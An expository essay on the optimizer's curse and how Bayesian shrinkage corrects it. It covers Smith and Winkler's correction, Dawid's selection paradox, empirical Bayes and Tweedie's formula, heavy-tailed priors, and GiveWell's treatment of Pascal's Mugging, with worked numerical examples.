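# Bayesian shrinkage as a remedy for the optimizer's curse, and its limits

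## Why the highest estimate disappoints and a posterior mean does not

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate. Picking the highest estimate is enough to cause this, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it can be large, and proposed a Bayesian remedy.

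Smith and Winkler start with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment and expect a large return, an example that the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. The analysis seems fair to her, but she still cannot quite believe the estimate. Smith and Winkler think she is right to doubt it, even if the analysts made no mistake.

Each option a decision maker considers has a true value, μ, which is the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would assign to it. She has only an estimate, V, from a limited analysis. In Smith and Winkler's example, the estimate comes from a $50,000 consulting study, while working out the true value might cost millions. Because μ is an average over possible outcomes, an investment with a high μ can still lose money, and nobody observes μ even afterwards. But luck evens out over many decisions,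 so the average gap between estimates and results for the chosen options approaches the average gap between V and μ. The average gap between V and μ for the chosen options is the expected disappointment.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average to zero over many repetitions of the same study on the same option.

### Three options worth nothing

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates, whatever the units.

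The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook passage that the same essay quotes, put it at about 2 for thirty options. It keeps growing as options are added, though more slowly, so the highest estimate is less believable when the shortlist is longer.

Equal true values are in a sense the worst case, since even a perfect analysis could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same errors as before. As Δ grows, the best option has the highest estimate more often, and the disappointment shrinks. The 2006 paper got the size of this effect wrong. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the error, and *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave new figures.

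| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, 2006 (wrong) | Expected disappointment, 2007 (correct) | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse fades much more slowly than the original paper reported. At a separation of one standard deviation, nearly two thirds of it remains, compared with about a quarter in the original figures. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) still reproduces those figures without the correction.

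Ben-Haim's notes also contain a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one because w has the higher estimate. The last term averages to zero over the errors, since V_b is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is b. So the first term, the disappointment, averages to zero or more. Its average is zero only if the highest estimate is certain to belong to the best option.

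The incorrect 2006 figures match the middle term, the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, lists both gaps among the definitions in use and notes that they suit different questions. At a separation of 1.0 they differ by 0.32, the average true value lost by sometimes picking the wrong option. An executive who has to live with her choice needs the larger gap, between the winning estimate and the true value of the option she picked.

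This assumes independent errors. Estimates for rival plans often share an input, such as the amount of oil in a field, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, at even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the expected disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always go the same way, the expected disappointment is zero, because choosing the higher estimate no longer makes an overestimate more likely. Negative correlation between the errors increases the expected disappointment.

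### Two ways to be unbiased

The chosen estimate can be too high on average even if every estimate is right on average.

An estimate V is unbiased if it averages to the true value μ when μ is held fixed and V varies, so that E[V | μ] = μ. The chooser knows V but not μ, and she wants the average true value across all the cases in which she would see these same estimates, E[μ | V]. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning". Unbiasedness does not guarantee that E[μ | V] equals V.

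Yekutieli (2008) illustrates the difference with a school example in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*. Academic ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and observed performance adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The measurement is unbiased, so students of ability 1 score 1 on average. Yet the students who score 1 have an average ability of only 0.5, because more students have abilities near 0 than near 2. A score of 1 therefore comes more often from a middling student on a good day than from a very able one on a bad day.

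Calculating the 0.5 from the score requires knowing how common each level of ability is in the population. This is the prior, the probability distribution of the true value before the estimate is known. Bayes' rule combines the prior with an error model, which gives the probability of each estimate for each true value. The result is the posterior distribution, and its average is the posterior mean. In the school example, the prior pulls the score halfway back to the population average. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage, and it gets stronger as the estimate gets noisier.

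### Choosing by posterior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to compute the posterior mean of every option, choose the option with the highest, and expect that value instead of V. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out a three-step proof that this removes the disappointment. Let m_i = E[μ_i | V] be the posterior mean of option i given all the estimates, and let k be the option with the highest m.

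1. Anyone who knows V also knows k and m_k, since these depend on V and on nothing else that is uncertain.
2. For any given V, the average true value of the chosen option is then E[μ_k | V], which is m_k by definition.
3. The disappointment, m_k − μ_k, therefore averages to zero for every V, and so it averages to zero overall.

The proof does not depend on k having the highest posterior mean. Under any rule that picks an option based on the estimates, the chooser is not disappointed on average, as long as she expects the option's value to equal its posterior mean. Picking the highest posterior mean matters because no other option has a higher average true value given V, so no other rule based on the same estimates does better on average.

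Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, locates the curse in the over-optimistic valuation, not in the choice. (He had published on the same problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler.) In the simplest case, shrinkage corrects the valuation without changing the choice. If the estimates have independent normal errors of equal variance and the options share one normal prior, shrinkage moves every estimate toward the same mean and preserves their order, so the executive makes the same investment but budgets for a smaller return.

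Shrinkage can change the ranking of options when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten labelled boxes of gold coins. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. Someone who chooses the highest label gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds. With a prior that puts most boxes within a few coins of 45, the estimate for the box labelled 60 falls below 50 and the exact one stays at 50, so they would choose the better box.

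### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the prior and the error model are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates this with a puzzle. Under a very wide prior, the posterior means are practically the same as the estimates, so the Bayesian does exactly what someone who takes the highest estimate at face value does. How can the Bayesian avoid disappointment if the other person can't?

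The argument depends on step 2, which averages over the chooser's own prior. By using a very wide prior, she assumes that the true values lie far apart. If they do, the bottom row of the table above applies, where the highest estimate nearly always belongs to the best option and there is little disappointment to remove. If the true values in fact lie close together, the top row applies, and her prior does not reduce the disappointment.

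Yekutieli simulated a similar failure using 100,000 true values from a known distribution, each estimated with a normal error. Yekutieli selected the 932 cases with the most extreme estimates and built intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With the right prior, 95.3% of the intervals for the selected cases did. With a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally plausible, only 65.4% did, even though the flat-prior intervals contained the true value in 95.1% of all 100,000 cases. A poor prior can thus give accurate coverage overall and still fail badly for the options with the highest estimates, which are the ones people choose.

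### Dawid's paradox

Oddly, the proof above contains no adjustment for selection. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. A posterior is already based on all the estimates, so it is the same whether the chooser settled on an option in advance or picked it for its high score. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes Dawid as writing that for a Bayesian "the face-value approach is fully valid". Classical statistics requires an adjustment for selection, and most people intuitively expect one too.

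*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the result with a simulation of drug testing. Each of 1,000 runs had ten compounds, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and estimation errors with standard deviation 2. Senn picked a compound at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest estimate in the other half, then fitted a line predicting true effect from estimate in each group. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners, close to the theoretical value of 0.2 for both. A compound with an estimate of 3 therefore has a true effect of 0.6 on average, whether it was picked at random or for having the highest estimate.

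The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options, and shrinkage corrects for this without using that number. The winning estimate tends to be higher when there are more options, and shrinkage removes a fixed fraction of it, four fifths in Senn's set-up. There, the highest of three estimates averages about 1.9 and the highest of ten about 3.4, so the average correction rises from 1.5 to about 2.8.

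The correction for selection comes entirely from the prior. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why the prior is enough. Specifying a complete prior means claiming to know how true effects vary across all compounds, as if one had already measured thousands of them with enormous samples. The noisy estimates for the nine other compounds add nothing to that knowledge.

Few people know that much, and the answer can depend heavily on what they assume instead. In the 2008 paper, Senn also considers compounds from a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. The estimates for the other compounds then do matter, because they carry information about the class. Suppose there are 100 compounds, the errors have half the variance of the true effects, the top estimate is 3 and the others average 1. If the compounds in a class are all equally good, Senn's formula corrects the 3 to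 about 1.0. If half of the variance in true effects lies within classes, it gives 2.0, and if nine tenths does, about 2.25. The prior for any one compound, taken alone, is the same in all three cases, which differ only in how alike the compounds in a class are. A single set of compounds offers limited evidence about how alike they are.

Even here, selection calls for no further correction if the chooser uses all the estimates. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculated the correction for someone who sees only the winning estimate. In one of their cases, with ten compounds and half of the variance within classes, a winning estimate of 3.25 shrinks to 0.65 if one ignores that it won, and to 0.40 if one takes that into account. An executive who sees the recommended project but not the list it came from is in much the same position, and she has reason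 to ask for the list.

Senn's 2013 post adds a case in which a Bayesian has to allow for selection even when the prior is fully known. Suppose somebody takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten samples and reports only the highest average. The selection matters here because all ten samples measure the same true value. Analysts who value one project in ten ways and report only the highest figure create the same problem.

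Dawid warned in response to the post that when people choose what to look at by optimizing over the data, the sensitivity of the result to the prior can be "enormously inflated", and that a prior picked for mathematical convenience may then lead to conclusions one should not believe.

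## Computing the correction and estimating its prior

The most convenient prior is a normal curve. If the errors are normal too, the posterior mean takes one line of arithmetic:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_V / σ_μ)²).

The error spread σ_V is the standard deviation of an estimate around its option's true value, and the true spread σ_μ is the standard deviation of true values across options. The shrinkage weight α is the estimate's weight in the corrected value.

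The formula averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior curve by the error curve, and the product of two normal curves is another normal curve, centred on the precision-weighted average of their centres. The estimate's share of the total precision is (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_μ²), which simplifies to α.

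Suppose a charity evaluator compares programs by lives saved per million dollars, and the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. A careful study whose error has a standard deviation of 50 has a precision of 1/2,500, four times the prior's 1/10,000. The weight on the study's estimate, α, is therefore 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a speculative program whose estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 200, the prior is four times as precise as the estimate, so α is 0.2 and the same estimate of 250 shrinks to 50.

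Only the ratio of the two spreads matters, so noisier estimates need no extra shrinkage if the true values are more spread out in the same proportion. σ_V is the spread of the errors, and a common mistake is to use the spread of the estimates instead. The careful estimates have a spread of 112 across programs, and using that for σ_V would give an α of 0.44 instead of the correct 0.8.

### When the correction changes the choice

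With 30 careful studies, the highest estimate typically exceeds the number of lives the program really saves by about 50, or a quarter. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 removes this excess without changing the ranking.

The order does change when 15 of the 30 programs are speculative, even though the speculative ones are no better or worse on average. On average, the highest careful estimate is then 194 lives, and its program saves 155. The highest speculative estimate averages 388, but its program saves only 78. In 10,000 simulated runs, choosing the highest raw estimate picked a speculative program 93% of the time, and about 70% of the time this was the worse of the two front-runners. Choosing the highest corrected value picked a careful program in 90% of runs and the better front-runner in 75%.

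Shrinkage can reorder options only if they differ in α or in prior mean. A difference in prior means can be enough. For example, if α is 0.8 for both options, one with an estimate of 250 and a prior mean of 0 shrinks to 200, while one with an estimate of 230 and a prior mean of 100 shrinks to 204.

### Estimating the prior from the same estimates

These results depend on knowing the true spread. If the spread is really 50 but the evaluator assumes it is 100, she shrinks the careful estimate of 250 to 200 when she should shrink it to 125. She therefore removes only 50 lives of an excess of 125.

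Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the collection of estimates that it will correct. As the statistician Bradley Efron describes it, the method typically adds the assumption that the true values are independent draws from one hidden prior. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

variance of the estimates = true variance + error variance.

An evaluator who knows the error variance can subtract it from the variance of the estimates to get the variance of the true values. For 30 careful studies, the estimates should have a variance of about 12,500, and subtracting 2,500 leaves 10,000. A variance computed from 30 numbers has a standard error of about 26%, so the result is 10,000 ± 3,300. That puts α between 0.73 and 0.84 and the corrected value of the 250 estimate between about 182 and 210, which is precise enough for most purposes.

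For 30 speculative programs, the same subtraction gives a true variance of 10,000 ± 13,000, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is negative in nearly a quarter of such samples. Within one standard error, α ranges from 0 to 0.37. Matching the accuracy of the careful studies would take about 465 speculative programs. The evaluator also has to know the error spread very accurately. If it is 220 and she believes it is 200, her estimate of α will average about 0.32, when the correct value is 0.17. Empirical Bayes is therefore least reliable for the noisiest estimates, which need the most correction.

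Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, work through real data from ten New York hospitals. Each hospital has an index of its success in coronary bypass surgery, scaled so that the state average is about 0 and the error spread is 1. The squares of the ten indices add up to 11.62, where errors alone would give about 10. Plain subtraction leaves 1.62 for true differences, so α is 1.62/11.62, or 0.14. Because dividing by a noisy total overstates the errors' share on average, the James–Stein estimator, a classic shrinkage rule, replaces the 10 with 8, which raises α to 0.31. The best hospital's index of 2.05 shrinks to 0.64 under James–Stein and to 0.29 under plain subtraction.

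Morris and Lysy estimate that the James–Stein rule cuts the total squared error for the ten hospitals from 10 to about 4.5. But the theorem behind it guarantees an improvement only in the total, not for the one hospital someone chooses. The rule also assumes equal error variances, which Morris writes he has never seen in hospital data.

An evaluator could estimate the spread of true values from the careful studies and apply it to the speculative ones. This works only if both kinds of program vary equally in true value. Hayashi (2025), in *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling*, rejects James–Stein for data on gene activity because the genes form a mixture of groups whose means are too far apart. A related problem arises if noise and true value are correlated. American census tracts where poor children do well later in life tend to have few poor children, and therefore noisy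 estimates. Shrinking every tract toward one national mean therefore shrinks the estimates for some of the best tracts the most.

The prior should also be fitted to estimates recorded before any selection. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, plotted over a million results from medical papers, each divided by its standard error, and found a large shortage between −2 and 2, where results are not statistically significant. They also collected 732 results from 51 articles whose authors had tested a list of variables before choosing among them, and in this sample small values were the most common. A prior fitted to the first set would be too wide and would shrink estimates too little. The same would happen if an evaluator kept records only for her shortlist and fitted the prior to those.

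### Tweedie's formula

Subtracting variances gives a complete correction only if the true values follow a normal curve. Tweedie's formula drops that condition but keeps the normal errors:

E[μ | V] = V + σ_V² × (slope of log f at V).

The function f is the density of the estimates, which shows how common each estimate is across all options. The formula does not include the prior. The statistician Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956, and in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron studied it as a way to correct selection bias.

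If higher estimates are rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate, for the same reason that a score of 1 pointed to an ability of 0.5 in the school example. For the careful studies, log f falls by 0.02 per life at an estimate of 250. Multiplying this slope by the error variance of 2,500 gives a correction of −50, so the corrected estimate is 200, as before.

Using the formula requires estimating the slope of f from the data. This is easy in the middle of a large collection but hard at the highest estimate, which has few neighbours below it and none above. The highest estimate is also the one the chooser most wants to correct. With thousands of genes, an analyst can fit a smooth curve through the upper tail, but with 30 programs the shape of the tail depends mostly on which curve she chooses to fit.

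### Letting the prior be uncertain

Empirical Bayes treats the fitted prior as if it were known. A hierarchical model also puts a probability distribution on the prior's mean and spread, and averages the corrected value over the plausible priors. Morris and Lysy favour a prior that treats all values of the true variance as equally plausible. For the ten hospitals, this gives an α of 0.43 and corrects the best index from 2.05 to 0.88. Three defensible methods thus correct the same index to 0.29, 0.64 or 0.88. Ten options are too few to settle which method is right, so an analyst should report the range.

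Hierarchical models can also relax the assumption that all options come from one normal curve. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model for online experiments at Meta in which the prior variance has one part common to all experiments and one specific to each, so some estimates shrink more than others. In the later version, Mudd and five co-authors (2026) report that the model had less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods, both in simulations and on real Meta experiments, even where the data substantially violated its assumptions.

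Smith and Winkler's general version places a joint prior on all the true values and models the errors jointly, so it can handle errors that the estimates share. In the normal case, a matrix replaces α, and each corrected value depends on every estimate. Suppose two speculative programs have estimates of 400 and 200. If their errors are independent, both estimates shrink by four fifths, to 80 and 40. Suppose instead that the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both estimates rest on the same guess about disease rates. An error in that guess moves both estimates together, which makes their average less reliable than before, but it cancels out of their difference, which becomes more reliable. The average of 300 therefore shrinks to 37, while the gap of 200 shrinks only to 111, giving corrected values of 92 and −19. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would correct the winner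 too much and, more seriously, would think the two programs much closer than they are.

*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007) applies a hierarchical model to a different kind of choice. Many school districts are comparing the same two methods of teaching mathematics, and each will use whichever does better there. Taking the higher average score in each district and averaging these across districts overstates the average score this policy will produce, because of the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer’s curse*, Gelman describes this paper and Smith and Winkler's as two cases of one principle. Smith and Winkler studied a single choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, whereas Rogard, Gelman and Lu studied many choices between two options.

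They compared the hierarchical model with a parametric bootstrap, which needs no prior. The bootstrap treats the estimates as if they were the true values, adds simulated errors, picks the winners again and measures how far the new winning estimates overshoot. It then subtracts the average overshoot from the original figure. The simulations had 20 districts with three observations per method in each. Both corrections reduced the bias by similar amounts. The hierarchical model also reduced the variance, but the bootstrap increased it so much that its total error was larger than with no correction.

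Shrinkage helped less with the choices themselves. All the averages were equally noisy, so shrinkage could change a choice only through the difference between the two methods' prior means. It did at least as well as picking the higher raw average when one method was clearly better nationwide, but it did not always do better when the methods were almost equal nationwide and the scores were noisy.

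A simple bootstrap also tends to correct too little, because estimates are more spread out than true values, so the options are further apart in the simulations than in reality. For 30 speculative programs, the highest estimate is too high by 365 lives on average, and the bootstrap would lower it by about 272. The bootstrap is still useful when nobody can defend a prior, and *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014) extends it to estimates that are not normal or that depend on each other.

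### Checking the result on fresh data

New measurements of the chosen options can show that the prior was right, which none of these calculations can do. Genetics has many such measurements because researchers routinely retest promising findings in new patients.

Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) used such follow-ups to test shrinkage directly in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies*. A genetic study scans up to hundreds of thousands of variants and reports those that pass a strict threshold, so the reported effects tend to be too large. Their prior combines a spike at exactly zero, for false alarms, with an even spread of positive effects. One version puts most of the probability on false alarms, another puts much less there, and a third averages the two, with weights that depend on how well each fits the data and how strict the threshold was. The effects below are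 logarithms of odds ratios, where 0 means no effect and 0.1 means about 10% higher odds of disease.

| Variant and disease | Reported | Sceptical prior | Trusting prior | Averaged | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs1800629, lymphoma | 0.432 | 0.005 | 0.196 | 0.150 | 0.255 |
| rs17696736, type 1 diabetes | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.148 |
| rs2542151, type 1 diabetes | 0.285 | 0.004 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.254 |
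| rs12191877, psoriasis | 1.026 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.024 | 0.971 |
| rs12983316, psoriasis | 0.308 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.127 | 0.086 |

The four studies include 16 variants with a follow-up, and the reported effect was too high for all 16. The averaged correction was closer to the follow-up for 14 of them. It was too low for nine and too high for seven, which is roughly the balance one would hope for from an unbiased correction. For the 15 variants measured as odds ratios, the correction reduced the average gap between estimate and follow-up from 0.12 to 0.07.

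The results for individual variants are less reassuring. The prior hardly matters for the psoriasis variant, where the evidence is overwhelming, but for variants that barely passed the threshold, the sceptical and trusting versions differ by a factor of 30 or more. No version helped with rs17696736, where the follow-up found half the reported effect. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two samples came from different populations, and shrinkage cannot correct for that. The follow-up figures for type 1 diabetes are probably somewhat too high themselves, because they were published only for variants that replicated.

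Xu and colleagues used simulations, where the true effect is known, to compare their averaged correction with the best of three corrections that use no prior. When the true effect was 0.095 and the chance of detecting it was 10%, the typical error was 0.148 with their correction and 0.273 with the best of the other three. This advantage disappeared as the chance of detection rose.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, document the inflation but do not test a Bayesian correction for it. They examine software that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. Published studies report predicted gains of 22% to 75%, calculated with the same kind of predictive model that chose the assignments. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial population in which a refugee's traits and the city both affect employment but do not interact,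 so no reassignment can raise total employment once every city is full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 new ones to 43 cities, and repeated this 250 times. The models predicted gains of around 60%, all of them spurious.

Many predictive models already pull their coefficients toward zero, a practice called regularization, but this does not always remove the curse. Bastani and colleagues give an example with two cities and one trait that helps refugees equally in both. Nearly all past refugees went to the second city, so one cannot tell from the data whether the trait helps in both cities or only in the second. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The optimizer then sends refugees with more of the trait to the second city. The predicted gain is about a fifth of the trait's effect, but the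 true gain is zero. Training a second model on separate data does not help, because that model splits the effect the same way.

Ridge regression gives a posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero for every coefficient. The example therefore uses shrinkage, but with a prior that suits the problem badly. It shrinks the model's coefficients towards zero, but the gain from reassigning people is what needs a sceptical prior.

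An unbiased check exists if past assignments were random. It counts only the refugees who were actually sent to their recommended city, and gives more weight to those whose match was less likely. If the 43 cities were of equal size, about 23 refugees out of 1,000 would count. In the simulations, this check was right on average but far too noisy to refute a predicted gain of 60%. The simulations do not show that real matching programs fail. The team whose method they imitate has since begun to run checks of this kind, with preliminary results that Bastani and colleagues call promising.

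## When a few options may be far better than the rest

A normal prior practically rules out an option that is far better than all the others. In a normal distribution, about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 10^23 lies more than ten above. Extreme values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a) once x is large. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a tail index of 2, doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by four, whether x is 10 or 10,000.

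If an estimate of 10 has a normal error with standard deviation 1, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shrinks it to 5. A power-law prior in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−2) shrinks it only to about 9.7. This follows from Tweedie's formula, which adds the error variance times the slope of log f to the estimate V, where f is the density of the estimates. Under the power-law prior, the density of true values falls as x^(−3). Errors of about 1 barely change the shape of this curve near 10, so f falls in nearly the same way. Log f is then roughly a constant minus 3 log V, and its slope is about −3/V, which gives a correction of about −0.3 at V = 10.

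An estimate of 10 can come from an exceptionally good option or a very large error. With the power-law prior, an option worth about 10 is rare, but an error of ten standard deviations is far rarer, so the estimate is almost certainly about right. With the normal prior, both are equally improbable, and the true value and the error are most likely 5 each. For a power-law prior with a different tail index a, the correction to an estimate V far out in the tail is −(a + 1)σ_V²/V, which gets smaller as the estimate grows. A normal prior centred on zero reduces every estimate by the same fraction.

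An analyst who wrongly assumes a normal prior therefore makes the largest reductions to the estimates that need them least. Mudd and co-authors simulated online experiments whose true effects had heavy tails. In the most extreme cases, shrinking every estimate with one normal prior did worse than leaving the estimates unadjusted. The hybrid model from the previous section did much better.

Outliers also distort a normal prior fitted to the data. In the simulations of *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes* (2026), replacing 5 of 1,000 test results with extreme values inflated the estimated prior variance more than tenfold. The other 995 estimates then shrink too little. A more robust estimator in the same paper limits the influence of extreme results. This protects the 995 estimates from that error but doesn't show whether the five extreme results are real.

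### When the errors have the heavier tail

If instead the true values are normal and the errors follow the power law, the same calculation applies with the roles exchanged, because an estimate is the sum of a true value and an error. For an estimate of 10, it attributes 9.7 to the error and 0.3 to the true value. In the table below, the heavy-tailed part follows a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with a tail index of 2.

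| Estimate | Corrected value, both normal | Heavy-tailed true values, normal errors | Normal true values, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.69 | 0.31 |

In the last column, the corrected value peaks at an estimate of about 3 and then falls toward zero, so an estimate of 3 gives a higher corrected value than an estimate of 10. If true values and errors both follow the heavy-tailed curve, the posterior mean for an estimate of 10 is again 5, by symmetry, but the true value is much more likely to be near 0 or near 10 than near 5.

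Philip Dawid set out conditions in 1973 under which a posterior disregards an observation that lies far enough from all other information, and Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions in 1979 that are easier to check. Later work covered the opposite case, in which the posterior disregards the prior and follows the data. In the table, the source with the heavier tail loses influence when the two conflict. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of such results in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* and warn that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use.

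Heavy-tailed errors occur in practice. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) describe heavy-tailed data as commonplace in the large trials that Amazon runs on its website and supply chain. With such data, even the average of a large sample may have an error far from normally distributed.

Unequal reliability has a similar effect, even if every study has normal errors. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the top performers need not be the most able if reliability varies enough, because an extreme result is then a sign of unreliability. The charity evaluator from the previous section would have this problem if half her programs had careful studies, half had speculative ones, and she could not tell which were which. An estimate of 220 lives would have a posterior mean of 86, but an estimate of 350 would have a posterior mean of only 80, because it almost certainly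 comes from a speculative study. The reversal disappears if she knows which kind of study she has. An estimate of 350 then has a posterior mean of 280 if the study is careful and 70 if it is speculative. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related reversal in repeated selection, where the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall.

### Errors that multiply

Cost-effectiveness estimates usually multiply several uncertain quantities, so they tend to be wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed amount. The usual remedy is to apply the formula for normal distributions to the logarithms of the estimates. Suppose the prior has a median of 1, and the prior and the error each have a spread of 1 in log10 units (a factor of ten). An estimate of 100 has a logarithm of 2, which shrinks halfway to the prior's 0, giving 1, so the posterior median is 10.

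The posterior mean is higher than the median because the posterior has a long right tail. The variance of the log value is 0.5 in base 10, or 2.65 in natural logarithms. The mean of a log-normal distribution is its median times e raised to half the natural-log variance, which is a factor of 3.8 here, so the posterior mean is about 38. The true value has only an 8% chance of exceeding 100, but those cases contribute more than half of the mean.

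Someone who wants the best result on average needs the mean, which falls proportionally much less than the median as noise increases. If the error had a spread of 2 instead of 1, the median would fall from 10 to 2.5, but the mean would fall only from 38 to 21.

The result also depends on what "unbiased" means. The calculation assumes that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and such estimates are 14 times too high on average. If the estimates are instead right on average in ordinary units, most of them are too low, and an estimate of 100 has a posterior mean of about 142. A reader, Guy Srinivasan, pointed out this ambiguity in the mathematics behind *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

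Multiplicative errors also increase shrinkage under a power-law prior, which would otherwise leave outlying estimates almost unchanged. If V is a high estimate, a is the prior's tail index, and s is the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms, the posterior mean is V × exp(−(a − ½)s²), so every high estimate shrinks by the same fraction. With a tail index of 1.5 and errors of about a factor of two, the posterior mean is 62% of the estimate.

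### Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky's post used shrinkage to answer a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people otherwise. The stranger can name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected value, however improbable the threat. This holds even for someone who is 99.99% sure that the claim is false, since 0.01% of a large enough number is still large.

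Karnofsky assumes a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of size X whose error has standard deviation X. The shrinkage weight is then 1/(X² + 1), so the claim shrinks to X/(X² + 1). This adjusted estimate peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls. A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so a mugger gains nothing by exaggerating.

The answer depends on the error growing quickly with the claim, X. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this in a comment on GiveWell's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, and suggested an error of X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the adjusted value still falls eventually, but with the square root it is X/(X + 1), which keeps rising toward 1. Karnofsky defended proportional errors because they hold constant the chance that the right figure is zero or less, which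 seemed reasonable to him for back-of-the-envelope estimates.

The normal prior is the more important assumption. Suppose the prior is instead symmetric with power-law tails, while the error is still normal with spread X. Such a rough estimate barely discriminates among values up to about X, so the chance that the true value is around X remains roughly what the prior gives it, X^(−a). Each such case contributes about X. Negative values of the same size cancel only part of this, because the estimate makes them less likely. The claim is therefore worth an amount proportional to

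X × X^(−a) = X^(1 − a), for a below 2.

If the tail index is above 2, the value falls as 1/X, as it does with a normal prior, so a claim 1,000 times larger is worth a thousandth as much. The larger claim is worth about a thirtieth as much if the index is 1.5, but four times as much if the index is 0.8, in which case the mugger can always name a large enough number. Karnofsky's answer works with a power-law prior if the tail index is above 1 and fails if it is below 1.

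Carl Shulman objected to the normal prior in a comment on the follow-up post. He noted that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. But under a normal prior centred on zero, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile would lie 128 standard deviations above the mean. No evidence could convince an evaluator that such a charity existed, because an error or a hoax would always be a likelier explanation. Shulman thought a log-normal prior had a milder form of the same problem, because it treats immensely valuable interventions as nearly impossible, which would imply that humanity has no long and populous future to protect.

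Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved. He considered a log-normal prior defensible and thought the analysis should broadly hold even for a power law. He is right about the log-normal prior if the error again grows with the claim. With the prior from the previous example and an error spread of log10 X, the posterior mean peaks at about 22, for claims of a few hundred, then declines toward the prior mean of 14. But if the error stays at a factor of ten for every claim, the posterior mean grows as the square root of X.

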